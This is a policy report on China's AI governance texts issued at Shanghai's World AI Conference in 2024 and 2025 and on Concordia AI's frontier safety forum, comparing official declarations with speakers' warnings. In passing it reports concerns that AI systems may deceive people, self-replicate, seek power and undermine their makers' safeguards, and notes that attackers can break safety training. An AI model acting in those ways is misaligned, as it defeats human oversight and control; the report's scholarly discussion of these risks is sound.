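# The official AI governance agenda of Shanghai's World AI Conference and the safety forum held within it, 2024–2026

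## What WAIC is, who speaks for the government there, and who runs the safety forum

The World AI Conference (WAIC), held annually in Shanghai since 2018, is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. In 2024 its organisers added "and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to the title, and each July since then China has used the conference to announce positions on how the world should govern artificial intelligence. The main results are the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance of 2024 (the Declaration), the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 (the Action Plan) and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and a treaty established in July 2026.

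Since 2024 the conference has also included a yearly forum on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, hosts this safety forum. Some of what people say there resembles China's official texts, but this is weak evidence that the forum influenced them, because several of its speakers also advise the government and at least one shared phrase is older than the forum.

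### From industrial policy to diplomacy

WAIC grew out of industrial planning. In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Shanghai's city government produced its own version within months. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) reports that the conference opened in 2018 and that the city then included it in its 2019–2021 action plan as a platform for gathering innovation resources from around the world.

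The first edition drew participants from nearly 40 countries and regions and more than 200 AI companies, according to USITO's *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence*, and Vice-Premier Liu He gave a keynote. Xi Jinping did not attend but sent a letter, which Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, read aloud, China Daily reported. In it Xi named law, security, employment, ethics and governance as areas where AI would raise new questions for countries to work on together. Later speakers included Henry Kissinger and Alibaba founder Jack Ma, who debated Elon Musk there in 2019.

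The turn to diplomacy is clearest in the list of hosts. A Chinese-language briefing, *关于 2023 世界人工智能大会情况介绍*, lists the 2023 hosts as the state planning commission, the industry and science ministries, the internet regulator, three scientific bodies and the city of Shanghai. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs was not among them. A year later, UNIDO (2024), the UN's industrial development organisation, whose director general attended, listed it first. The organisers had already called WAIC a "governance chamber" in 2023, but as the last of four roles, after technology weathervane, application showcase and industry accelerator. The state broadcaster CGTN (2024) therefore slightly overstated the change when it said that 2024 was the first time the conference had emphasised AI safety and governance.

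The speakers also became more senior. Li Qiang, who had read out Xi's letter in 2018, spoke at the opening in 2024 and 2025 as Premier, China's second-ranked official. Nobody so senior had attended before 2024, according to the *Special Edition* of Concordia AI's newsletter on the 2025 conference. Xi came in person for the first time in July 2026 (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at that year's opening ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

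Meanwhile, fewer Western celebrities attended. Thome found none of the well-known Western technologists and former officials of earlier years at the 2026 conference, although the listing in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter shows that the safety forum still featured Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The conference was also still a trade fair. More than 1,100 companies took part in 2026, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) estimates intended purchases at 20.36 billion yuan, a quarter more than the year before.

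### Whose words count as the government's

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, attended the 2026 conference and described it in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from Stanford University. The public crowded into an exhibition hall full of humanoid robots, while leaders gave speeches in a separate building across the street. The programme there has several layers, and how far a statement counts as China's position depends on which layer it comes from.

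The opening ceremony carries the most authority. The Premier speaks there, though in 2026 the President did, and Shanghai's party secretary announced the Declaration there in 2024. In 2025 the government released only a summary of Li's speech, but Concordia AI's staff heard all of it in the hall.

The ministerial meeting, which China first held in 2024, is the most clearly diplomatic part of the programme. More than 30 countries and international organisations attended in 2025, and China's science minister, a vice foreign minister and the mayor of Shanghai spoke. Concordia AI read the official summary as focusing on cooperation with poorer countries and giving much less space to risk.

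In 2024 the flagship sessions were three main forums, on global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers, according to People's Daily (2024), the Communist Party's newspaper. In 2025 the organisers held one main forum, which several ministries backed and which was in effect an extension of the opening ceremony. They also held two plenary sessions, one on scientific frontiers and one on development and safety. Officials share these stages with foreign scientists and former technology executives, so a warning given there may reflect government policy or only the speaker's own opinion.

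Most of the conference takes place in a hundred or more smaller forums. *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024*, the organisers' press release carried by Barchart, gives a total of 107 for that year. Shanghai Municipal Government's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025), published before that year's conference, announced 100, on subjects including computing power, robotics and young talent. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, or about one in seven. Although the number barely changed, the subject gained standing in 2025, when the plenary on development and safety became the first flagship session to focus explicitly on safety.

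The safety forum belongs to this bottom layer. According to Concordia AI, Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, gave the opening remarks in 2024. This suggests that the city welcomed the forum, but it doesn't mean the forum's speakers spoke for the state. Concordia AI is also not the only organizer in this area. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) ran a forum on governing frontier AI one day earlier, according to its *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), and held another in 2026.

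### Concordia AI and its forum

Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, introduced it at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit as a "Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance". Tse founded the organisation after working as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to his profile for a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). Concordia AI publishes a newsletter and a regular report on the state of AI safety in China, and it runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. In 2025 it wrote a risk management framework for such models with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated research institute. Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia AI, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

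Much of what English-language readers can learn about WAIC's safety sessions comes from Concordia AI, which also takes part in them. Its summaries are detailed, and it often points out where officials were vague, but it chooses what to cover and puts its own forum at the centre.

Concordia AI first held the safety forum at WAIC on 5 July 2024, as the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. The 2025 edition dropped the word "Frontier", and the 2026 edition was called the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. "Agentic" describes systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves. No record of an earlier edition at WAIC has been found. But on 9 December 2023, well before the Declaration appeared, Concordia AI chaired a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Sub-Forum in Hong Kong, at a conference organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Thirteen guests, including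 people from the AI companies Anthropic and xAI, discussed what scientists and developers could do about frontier risks and how governments might cooperate. Zhou Bowen, then a professor at Tsinghua, talked about governing a model through its whole life cycle. Seven months later, as director of Shanghai AI Lab, he gave the closing remarks at the first safety forum in Shanghai.

The choice of speakers matters because some of them have also advised the government. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, who also spoke at the 2024 forum, explains that Chinese advisory bodies tend to consist of academics, whereas company executives often dominate the American debate. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) gives two examples. Gao Wen, director of a major AI laboratory, once led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's leadership body of 24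 officials. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, chaired the expert committee that wrote a set of AI ethics norms for the science ministry in 2021. Gao and Xue both spoke at the 2024 safety forum. If an idea appears both at the forum and in a government text, such people could have carried it in either direction, or brought it to both from somewhere else.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

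The official texts from WAIC derive from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General five days later with a cover letter (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), consists of a preamble and eleven one-paragraph suggestions.

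Sovereignty comes near the top of the text. China says that anyone who supplies AI products to another country should obey that country's laws, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs. Under the heading of AI "for good", it calls for cooperation against misuse by terrorists and organised crime, and asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent with military AI. It also says that every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It therefore objects to "exclusive groups" and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, but does not name those responsible. People's Daily was more direct after the 2024 conference and condemned building a "small yard, high fence", Washington's own phrase for its controls on technology exports.

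The last suggestion is that developing countries should have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, that richer countries should help them close the gap, and that talks on an international body to govern AI should take place within the UN framework.

One of the Initiative's eleven paragraphs covers technical safety. In it, China proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk and asks developers to make them easier to explain and predict, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan traces that last demand, almost word for word, to the science ministry's 2021 ethics norms. It was already in Chinese policy before Concordia AI held a forum at WAIC, or even its earlier one in Hong Kong. The Initiative doesn't mention frontier models or list things an AI system must never do.

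Officials and outside readers agree that the WAIC texts build on the Initiative. People's Daily described the 2024 conference as a step in implementing it, and the law firm Akin's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024) called the Declaration a further refinement of it.

### Words that translate badly

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for preventing harm in general and "security" where there is an attacker, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. Some translators write "safety/security". The ambiguity matters because *anquan* can refer to an AI system escaping its makers, to hackers stealing a model, or to a chatbot discussing a forbidden political subject. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations, and Sheehan points out that their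 purpose was to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and of material that infringed citizens' rights. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

Context can often settle what *anquan* means. In July 2024, a few weeks after that year's WAIC, the party leadership issued a major policy document calling for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause came in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while AI-generated content had a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, though it remained unclear which ones.

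"Controllable" (*kekong*) is just as ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing for DigiChina, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings. Party leaders had for years promised AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. In a WAIC text, "controllable" may therefore not refer to keeping AI systems from escaping human control.

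Loss of control (*shikong*) is the more specific risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. Chinese standards experts addressed this risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, a non-binding document from two bodies under the internet regulator. The experts wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and they proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge the framework to be mainly a domestic guide to future technical standards, partly because the regulator released it at a Chinese cybersecurity week and not at the UN. By the same test, the WAIC texts are mainly diplomatic, so they are better evidence of what China wants other countries to hear than of what its regulators will require.

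A red line is a capability or behaviour that an AI system must never reach or show. The framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, for instance, includes red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and self-replication. Capacity building means helping developing countries obtain AI skills, infrastructure, data and institutions, for example through training places and cooperation centres. On 1 July 2024, three days before the Declaration, the UN General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on capacity building with the support of more than 140 countries.

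## 2024: the Shanghai Declaration and the safety forum held the next day

Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference on 4 July and cited the new UN resolution on capacity building as one of China's contributions to AI governance. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the three proposals he then made. First, countries should innovate together through joint research, cross-border data flows, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains. Second, they should close the digital divide by helping developing countries build capacity and by offering cheap AI services to small businesses and the public. Third, they should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards and create an international mechanism with universal participation, so that AI stays "safe, reliable, and controllable".

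Safety comes up only in the last proposal, and the summary names no specific danger from advanced models. The request for free trade in equipment was more pointed, since the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Premier Li had been more explicit about control that January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he called human control over AI a red line, according to Concordia AI.

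### The five parts of the Declaration

Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, announced the Declaration at the same ceremony. The text, which the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office posted as the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has a short preamble and five parts, and is roughly a thousand words long in English.

The first part, on development, is the longest. It covers research in fields such as healthcare and agriculture, the effect of AI on jobs, and the use of AI in industry, starting with manufacturing, logistics and mining. Much of the rest is about access. The Shanghai Declaration calls for platforms for transferring technology, a fair distribution of AI infrastructure, and equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries. It opposes "technical barriers" and "discriminatory and exclusive data training". It also repeats the demand from Xi's 2023 Initiative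 that suppliers obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and adds that they should respect those countries' religious and cultural traditions.

The second part, "Maintaining AI safety", begins with data security and privacy. Its first commitment is to write data protection rules and make different countries' rules compatible. The next paragraph, the most technical, calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It also encourages each country, "in light of their national conditions", to pass laws, test AI systems according to their level of risk and set up ethical review of research. Industry is to write its own "self-discipline norms". The remaining three paragraphs deal with hacking and malware, the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation, its use by terrorists, extremists and organised crime, the theft of personal data, and the need for ethical guidelines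 with broad international support.

Almost every danger in this part comes from people, whether hackers, propagandists, terrorists or data thieves. Only the demand for monitoring implies that an AI system could itself behave dangerously. The Declaration promises to use AI to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision", but this requires human oversight only for that one use of AI. Its preamble lists controllability among the things to ensure, but the Declaration has no equivalent of the 2023 Initiative's general demand for human control.

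The declaration doesn't mention loss of control, red lines or capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer would have to add protections or stop. It gives developers of frontier AI no specific duties beyond the general ones on accountability and self-discipline. Chinese officials left these ideas out although they were familiar with them, as Li's remark at Davos shows. Concordia AI reports that the ministerial meeting at the same conference discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety.

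The other three parts are brief. The third supports the United Nations as the "main channel" for a global governance mechanism and calls for a stronger voice for developing countries. It also includes a promise that countries will share their methods of testing, certifying and regulating AI. The fourth is about consulting the public and teaching people about AI, and the fifth is about using AI for sustainable development, healthcare, education and elderly care.

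### Who issued it, and with what force

The Declaration lists no signatories. It reads like a communiqué negotiated by several governments, full of "we agree", "we resolve" and "we decide", but it never identifies who "we" are.

Accounts from the time differ on who issued the Shanghai Declaration. The Foreign Ministry's summary of the ceremony credits the conference. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) reports that the event "adopted" the Declaration, while China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), published the same day, reports that the city "released" it. Roberts (2024), in *China’s ambitions for global AI governance*, also names Shanghai's government as the issuer. Chinese reporters treated the content as national policy. Zhu (2024), in *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, wrote that it represented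 "China's stance on artificial intelligence", and Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) presents it the same way. New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024) notes that the Foreign Ministry put an English version on its website.

These accounts are compatible if the Declaration is a statement of China's position that Shanghai announced and the Foreign Ministry endorsed by publishing it. It therefore binds nobody. Xinhua reported that attendees from around the world widely endorsed China's proposals, but their praise doesn't commit their governments. Unlike the UN resolution on capacity building, which had named co-sponsors, the Declaration ends by looking forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry. It sets no deadlines and assigns no institution to follow up.

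Roberts, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, concluded that the text "carries little significance" in isolation and matters as part of a wider Chinese push. Roberts sees that push as largely a reaction to Western-led bodies writing AI principles without China and to ChatGPT, which had caught Chinese policymakers off guard. Cai (2024), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more favorable in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*. Cai credits the Declaration with "concrete strategies" for cooperation and considers China's stance largely consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risks that China and other countries endorsed at a British summit in November 2023. Roberts's assessment is more accurate on detail, because the Shanghai text has few concrete steps. The text is consistent with Bletchley on international cooperation,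 which is the overlap Cai has in mind, but less so on risk, since the Bletchley text covers problems of controlling advanced models as well as their misuse.

### Safety research and how much to spend on it

Zhuang Mudi, a Shanghai official, opened the safety forum on 5 July and cited the 2023 Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration and the city's policy for promoting its AI industry, according to Concordia AI's account. Zhuang said Shanghai would explore testing for large models and support safety researchers. The city set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance that month, but Concordia AI had found no news of its activity by early 2025.

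The forum had four themes: safety research, safety testing, guidance for policymakers and international cooperation. In the first session, speakers agreed that existing methods could not make advanced models safe. Yoshua Bengio presented the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety. Because current techniques are weak, he called for risk thresholds, early-warning mechanisms and investment in systems that are safe by design. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained that attackers can easily break today's safety training, and described newer methods that steer a model's behaviour by changing its internal representations. In the discussion, Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about AI systems that copy and improve themselves, and Song called for early detection of agents that seek power as a step towards some other goal.

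Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua, listed loss of control and existential risk among the main concerns. Zhang proposed tiered regulation, methods for identifying AI-generated content, clear red lines for developing and using AI, better international communication, and devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety. Later in the day, Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported devoting one third to safety.

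Both figures are far above what people at the conference believed the current level to be. Wenhui Bao, a Shanghai newspaper, reported a claim from the opening day that 99% of computing power went to making AI more capable and less than 1% to safety, on the page that carried 史's *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识* (2024). The claim isn't a precise baseline for either target, because the newspaper gave no source for it and computing power is only one part of a research budget, but it does suggest how large a change Zhang and Ji were asking for.

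### The 45-degree law

Shanghai AI Lab's more general answer to the same imbalance was the "45-degree law", which its director, Zhou Bowen, presented to the main plenary on 4 July and again in closing remarks at the safety forum. *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024), a report for Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, describes the graph Zhou showed the plenary, with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Zhou argued that capability was growing exponentially while safety work consisted of scattered techniques that developers added afterwards, and that this left AI "lame".

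A line at 45 degrees represents equal progress on both axes. Zhou allowed for short-term swings but said that AI should not stay below the line for long. He said it should not stay above the line for long either, because too much caution would hold back development and commercial use. At the forum, Wang Yingchun, a colleague of Zhou's, described the balance as a ratio of about one to one. The "law" is therefore a target, which Zhou said the world was not meeting.

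To get back to the line, Zhou proposed a ladder of three stages. In the first, developers train models to match human preferences. In the second, they intervene inside a model to learn what causes its behaviour. In the third, the model can examine the effects of its own actions and consider what would have happened if it had acted differently. Zhou thought most of the field was still at the first stage, with some attempts at the second.

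That December, Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Zhou, turned the idea into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). The paper places red lines in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety low. The five red lines are autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks and deception. They came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. The paper adds "yellow lines" before the red ones, as early-warning thresholds beyond which a model would need stricter testing and protection. This is close to what Bengio had requested at the forum.

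A 45-degree slope has a definite meaning only if safety and capability are measured on a common scale, and the position paper doesn't provide one. Shanghai AI Lab later used benchmark scores. Its *SafeWork-R1* (2025) plotted a model's safety and capability scores during training and reported an average gain of 46.54% on safety benchmarks over the original model, with no loss of general ability. This suggests that developers can improve both together, at least on the tests they choose, but it doesn't show that one point on a safety benchmark offsets one point of capability. *R²AI* (2025), which builds on the same law, still found safety far behind capability.

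### Testing and the argument over risk

At the forum's second session, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, introduced CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark. He stressed its use in checking red lines and its coverage of social ethics. According to Concordia AI, the April version tested for ethics, data security and content security, with some questions on hazardous chemicals and anti-human tendencies. The Declaration also covers most of these topics. Wei argued that independent testers provide a public good and can lower the cost of safety for companies.

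Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, said evaluators should test whole systems as well as models and try both ordinary and hostile use. Meserole also recommended measuring marginal risk, meaning how much more harm someone could do with the AI than with, say, a web search. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab said researchers still understood the risks of large models poorly. Both wanted international cooperation, and Meserole suggested starting with a shared vocabulary, so that "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) means the same thing everywhere.

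The sharpest disagreement with the Declaration came in the session on guidance. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, described the limits of regulating AI by risk. She said China was instead pursuing a strategy based on values, which separates immediate risks from uncertain future effects and weighs short-term needs against long-term ones. She called China a "leading follower" whose rules must help the technology grow while assigning legal responsibility reasonably.

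This view is in tension with the Declaration, which had called for testing "based on AI risk levels" the day before, as Xi's Initiative had in 2023. Cai lists such testing first among the solutions that China offers the world. The two views can coexist if risk levels determine how strictly to test a system but not how to organise AI law as a whole. Even so, anyone who took Zhang's speech as China's position would have misread the official text. The audience had also heard Zhang Ya-Qin recommend a tiered approach earlier in the programme.

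### How countries might cooperate

In the final session, Matt Sheehan argued for "safety in parallel" ahead of "safety by agreement". He expected national leaders to struggle to agree on AI safety quickly, but thought technical and policy experts in China and the United States could meanwhile compare good practice, which each country could apply at home. An agreement between leaders might follow. In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which shows that leaders could settle a narrow question without a broader consensus on AI.

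Other speakers wanted more formal arrangements. Robert Trager of Oxford proposed international safety standards, with a reporting system to encourage countries to adopt them. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, presented a framework convention, a treaty in which countries first agree on general principles and then negotiate detailed protocols. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for a central AI office at the UN.

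The Declaration gives the UN the main role, as Zeng would like, but it leaves each country to write its own laws and asks countries to exchange testing methods, which is close to Sheehan's parallel approach.

### Common ground and differences

The Declaration came out before the forum met on 5 July, so the forum's speeches could not have influenced it. Testing and shared standards were prominent in both, but "testing" could refer to different kinds of tests. The tests that China already required for public chatbots, like its earlier evaluations of algorithms, mainly concerned content. A government could satisfy the Declaration with such tests, but many of the forum's speakers wanted tests for dangerous capabilities and for models that act against their developers' wishes.

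The Declaration and the forum's speakers also agree on human oversight, but the speakers spent more time on how it might fail. They discussed loss of control, red lines and spending targets, none of which is in the Declaration. The Declaration gives far more space to economic development, equal access to technology and data protection. The two differ partly because Concordia AI had organised a forum about frontier safety, while the government was addressing countries that mostly don't build frontier models.

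Speakers also raised concerns about AI's risks outside the safety forum. At the plenary on 4 July, the conference's most prominent stage, Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said that AI could become powerful enough to threaten human survival, 郜 and colleagues reported. The declaration that officials released the same day did not mention such grave risks. At another forum that day, Xue Lan, who spoke at the safety forum on 5 July, listed loss of control among the technical challenges, but also warned against regulating so far ahead of the technology that industry loses confidence, according to 史.

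## 2025: the Global AI Governance Action Plan and that year's safety forum

Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference on 26 July with much the same message as the year before. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) summarised his three suggestions: make AI accessible to everyone, innovate together, and govern AI jointly. Li acknowledged that AI's risks were "drawing widespread attention" and argued that humans should always control the technology, Concordia AI reported. He also wanted countries to agree on a "widely accepted global governance framework" soon, according to Sixth Tone's *As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight*.

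The official summary of the speech added little to what China had already said about safety. The Action Plan, released the same day, has more detail.

### Six principles and thirteen points

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) begins with six principles. AI should be a force for good and serve humanity, respect national sovereignty, fit countries' development goals, be safe and controllable, be fair and inclusive, and develop through open cooperation. All six are familiar from Xi's 2023 Initiative. The US standards body ANSI notes in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) that the plan builds on that Initiative. The principles are followed by 13 points, each about a paragraph long.

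| Subject | Points | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Development and infrastructure | 1–4, 7, 9 | Use AI throughout industry and public services; build data centres, networks and clean power; set standards for AI's use of energy and water |
| Open source | 5 | Build cross-border communities and platforms, with compliance rules and safety guidelines |
| Data and standards | 6, 8 | Share high-quality data lawfully; write technical standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies |
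| Safety | 10 | Assess, test and grade risks; share information; prepare for emergencies |
| United Nations | 11 | Set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| Capacity building | 12 | Help developing countries with infrastructure, laboratories, training and data |
| Companies and researchers | 13 | Keep developers, scholars and officials in different countries in contact |

Development gets the most space, as it did in 2024. Liang Zheng (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University, welcomed this in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for China's state news agency. Liang contrasted the plan with the White House's AI action plan, issued three days earlier, which called for tighter export controls and for countering certain countries' influence in international bodies. Liang also described the Chinese plan as a joint release with international partners that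 reflected broad consensus, but the published text names no partners and, like the 2024 Declaration, has no signatories.

### The safety provisions

Most of the plan's safety provisions are in point 10, which calls for timely risk assessments and "targeted" measures to prevent or respond to the risks they find. It proposes that countries explore "categorized and tiered management", in which the rules for an AI system depend on its type and risk. It also proposes that they build a testing system, share information about threats and develop emergency responses. The plan calls for more investment in research and for making AI more interpretable, meaning that people can work out why a model produced a particular result. It also proposes ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

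Point 5 is about open source. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and alter the model, and the developer can't recall it. Chinese companies publish many such models. According to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba alone had released more than 400 in its Qwen series by February 2026, with over a billion downloads from the main sharing platform. The plan encourages this openness but calls for "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities", and it limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources without defining that term.

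Point 12 of the plan lists platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments among the things that leading AI countries could offer developing ones, along with joint laboratories and training courses. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results, so a company doesn't have to repeat the tests in every market. Like the Declaration, the plan doesn't specify whether the assessments should cover dangerous abilities or only content.

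Point 9 also calls for regular safety assessments of the AI that governments use in public services. Point 13 encourages companies to cooperate on safety, and encourages "research think tanks and international forums" to set up platforms where researchers, developers and regulators can talk. Concordia AI does this kind of work, and had been running its forum for a year by then.

The 2024 Declaration had already called for risk-based testing, traceability and the exchange of testing methods. The 2025 plan adds emergency response, the sharing of threat information, safety guidelines for open source and mutual recognition. It also adds a call for more spending on research but gives no figure, whereas speakers at the 2024 safety forum had proposed 10% or even a third of research budgets. The plan drops the Declaration's passages on terrorists and on the manipulation of public opinion, and refers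 only generally to "misuse and abuse".

The larger omissions are the same as in 2024. The plan has nothing on loss of control, red lines or frontier models as a separate category, and nothing that would oblige a developer to stop. The preamble mentions controllability, but the plan Li was launching does not include his point that humans should always control AI.

Concordia AI saw strong support for international safety measures in the plan but doubted its practical effect, because WAIC had issued it, not the central government directly, and nobody had publicly identified a government body or mechanism to carry it out. As with the Declaration, the Foreign Ministry's publication of the text partly answers the doubt about who issued it, but not the doubt about implementation. The plan repeatedly uses the phrase "we need to" without naming a responsible ministry or a deadline.

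### Warnings from the main stages

Some speakers that week, several of them close to the government, were much more specific about AI's dangers than the plan was. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, gave a keynote at the main forum. He said AI was beginning to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, it could develop beyond what people can forecast or control. He also warned that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by Zheng on frontier risks. The content of his Politburo briefing is not public, so the speech doesn't show that China's leaders heard the same warning.

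Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, compared the technology to a pet tiger. An owner must either train the tiger not to attack or get rid of it, and Hinton said getting rid of AI was not possible, Sixth Tone reported. He also met Shanghai's party secretary and a vice minister of science. The official accounts of those meetings mention safety and human control but name no particular risks.

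The same afternoon, the China AI Safety and Development Association held the plenary on development and safety. According to Tsinghua University, the association was launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 by universities, research institutes and think tanks, including Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai AI Lab. It presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. Its official status was unclear until Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the state planning commission, told the plenary that its founders had set it up "with the support of the government".

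Yu Xiaohui, head of the think tank CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because CAICT drafts standards and advises ministries, his warning carries more weight than one from a visiting scientist would. But he gave it only in a speech, and the Action Plan published that day doesn't mention any of these weapons.

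The plenary also produced the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It updates voluntary promises that Chinese companies first made in December 2024 on safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency. The new version adds promises to take part in international dialogue and to prevent risks in "frontier fields". Concordia AI pointed out that the framework doesn't define those risks and omits the earlier version's references to agents and robots. Five companies joined the 17 original signatories.

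CAICT planned to promote the commitments through company disclosures and testing, according to Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site. By the conference, it had collected 43 examples of how companies were applying them, but Concordia AI found these fairly generic. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, was missing from the second round. It added that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them.

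### The Shanghai Consensus and the safety forum

Scientists and policy experts signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at a private meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July, the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It is not a government text and did not come from WAIC. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

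The signatories warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control, and said that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safeguards. Earlier statements in the series had described such risks as mostly in the future. The signatories asked frontier developers to give assurances of safety, called on countries to commit to verifiable red lines, and urged investment in systems that are safe by design. When the group met again in London in April 2026, it turned to misuse, and warned that within a year people with little skill might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states had managed before.

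The Consensus appeared about a day before the Action Plan, too late to have had much effect on it. The two groups overlapped somewhat, however. Xue Lan, who spoke at the association's plenary, signed the Consensus, as did Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, and researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, one of the association's founders.

Concordia AI's AI Safety and Governance Forum was one of that year's 16 smaller forums on the subject. It had neither the plenary's official backing nor a joint statement like the scientists'. Concordia AI described the main-stage speeches at length in its conference newsletter but covered those at its own forum in a separate summary and video recordings.

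That week, Concordia AI also held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI with the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua. Its rules barred participants from attributing remarks. The subject is close to the Action Plan's clause on emergency response. Concordia AI also released reports on AI safety in China and in Singapore, and Shanghai AI Lab published its joint Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI.

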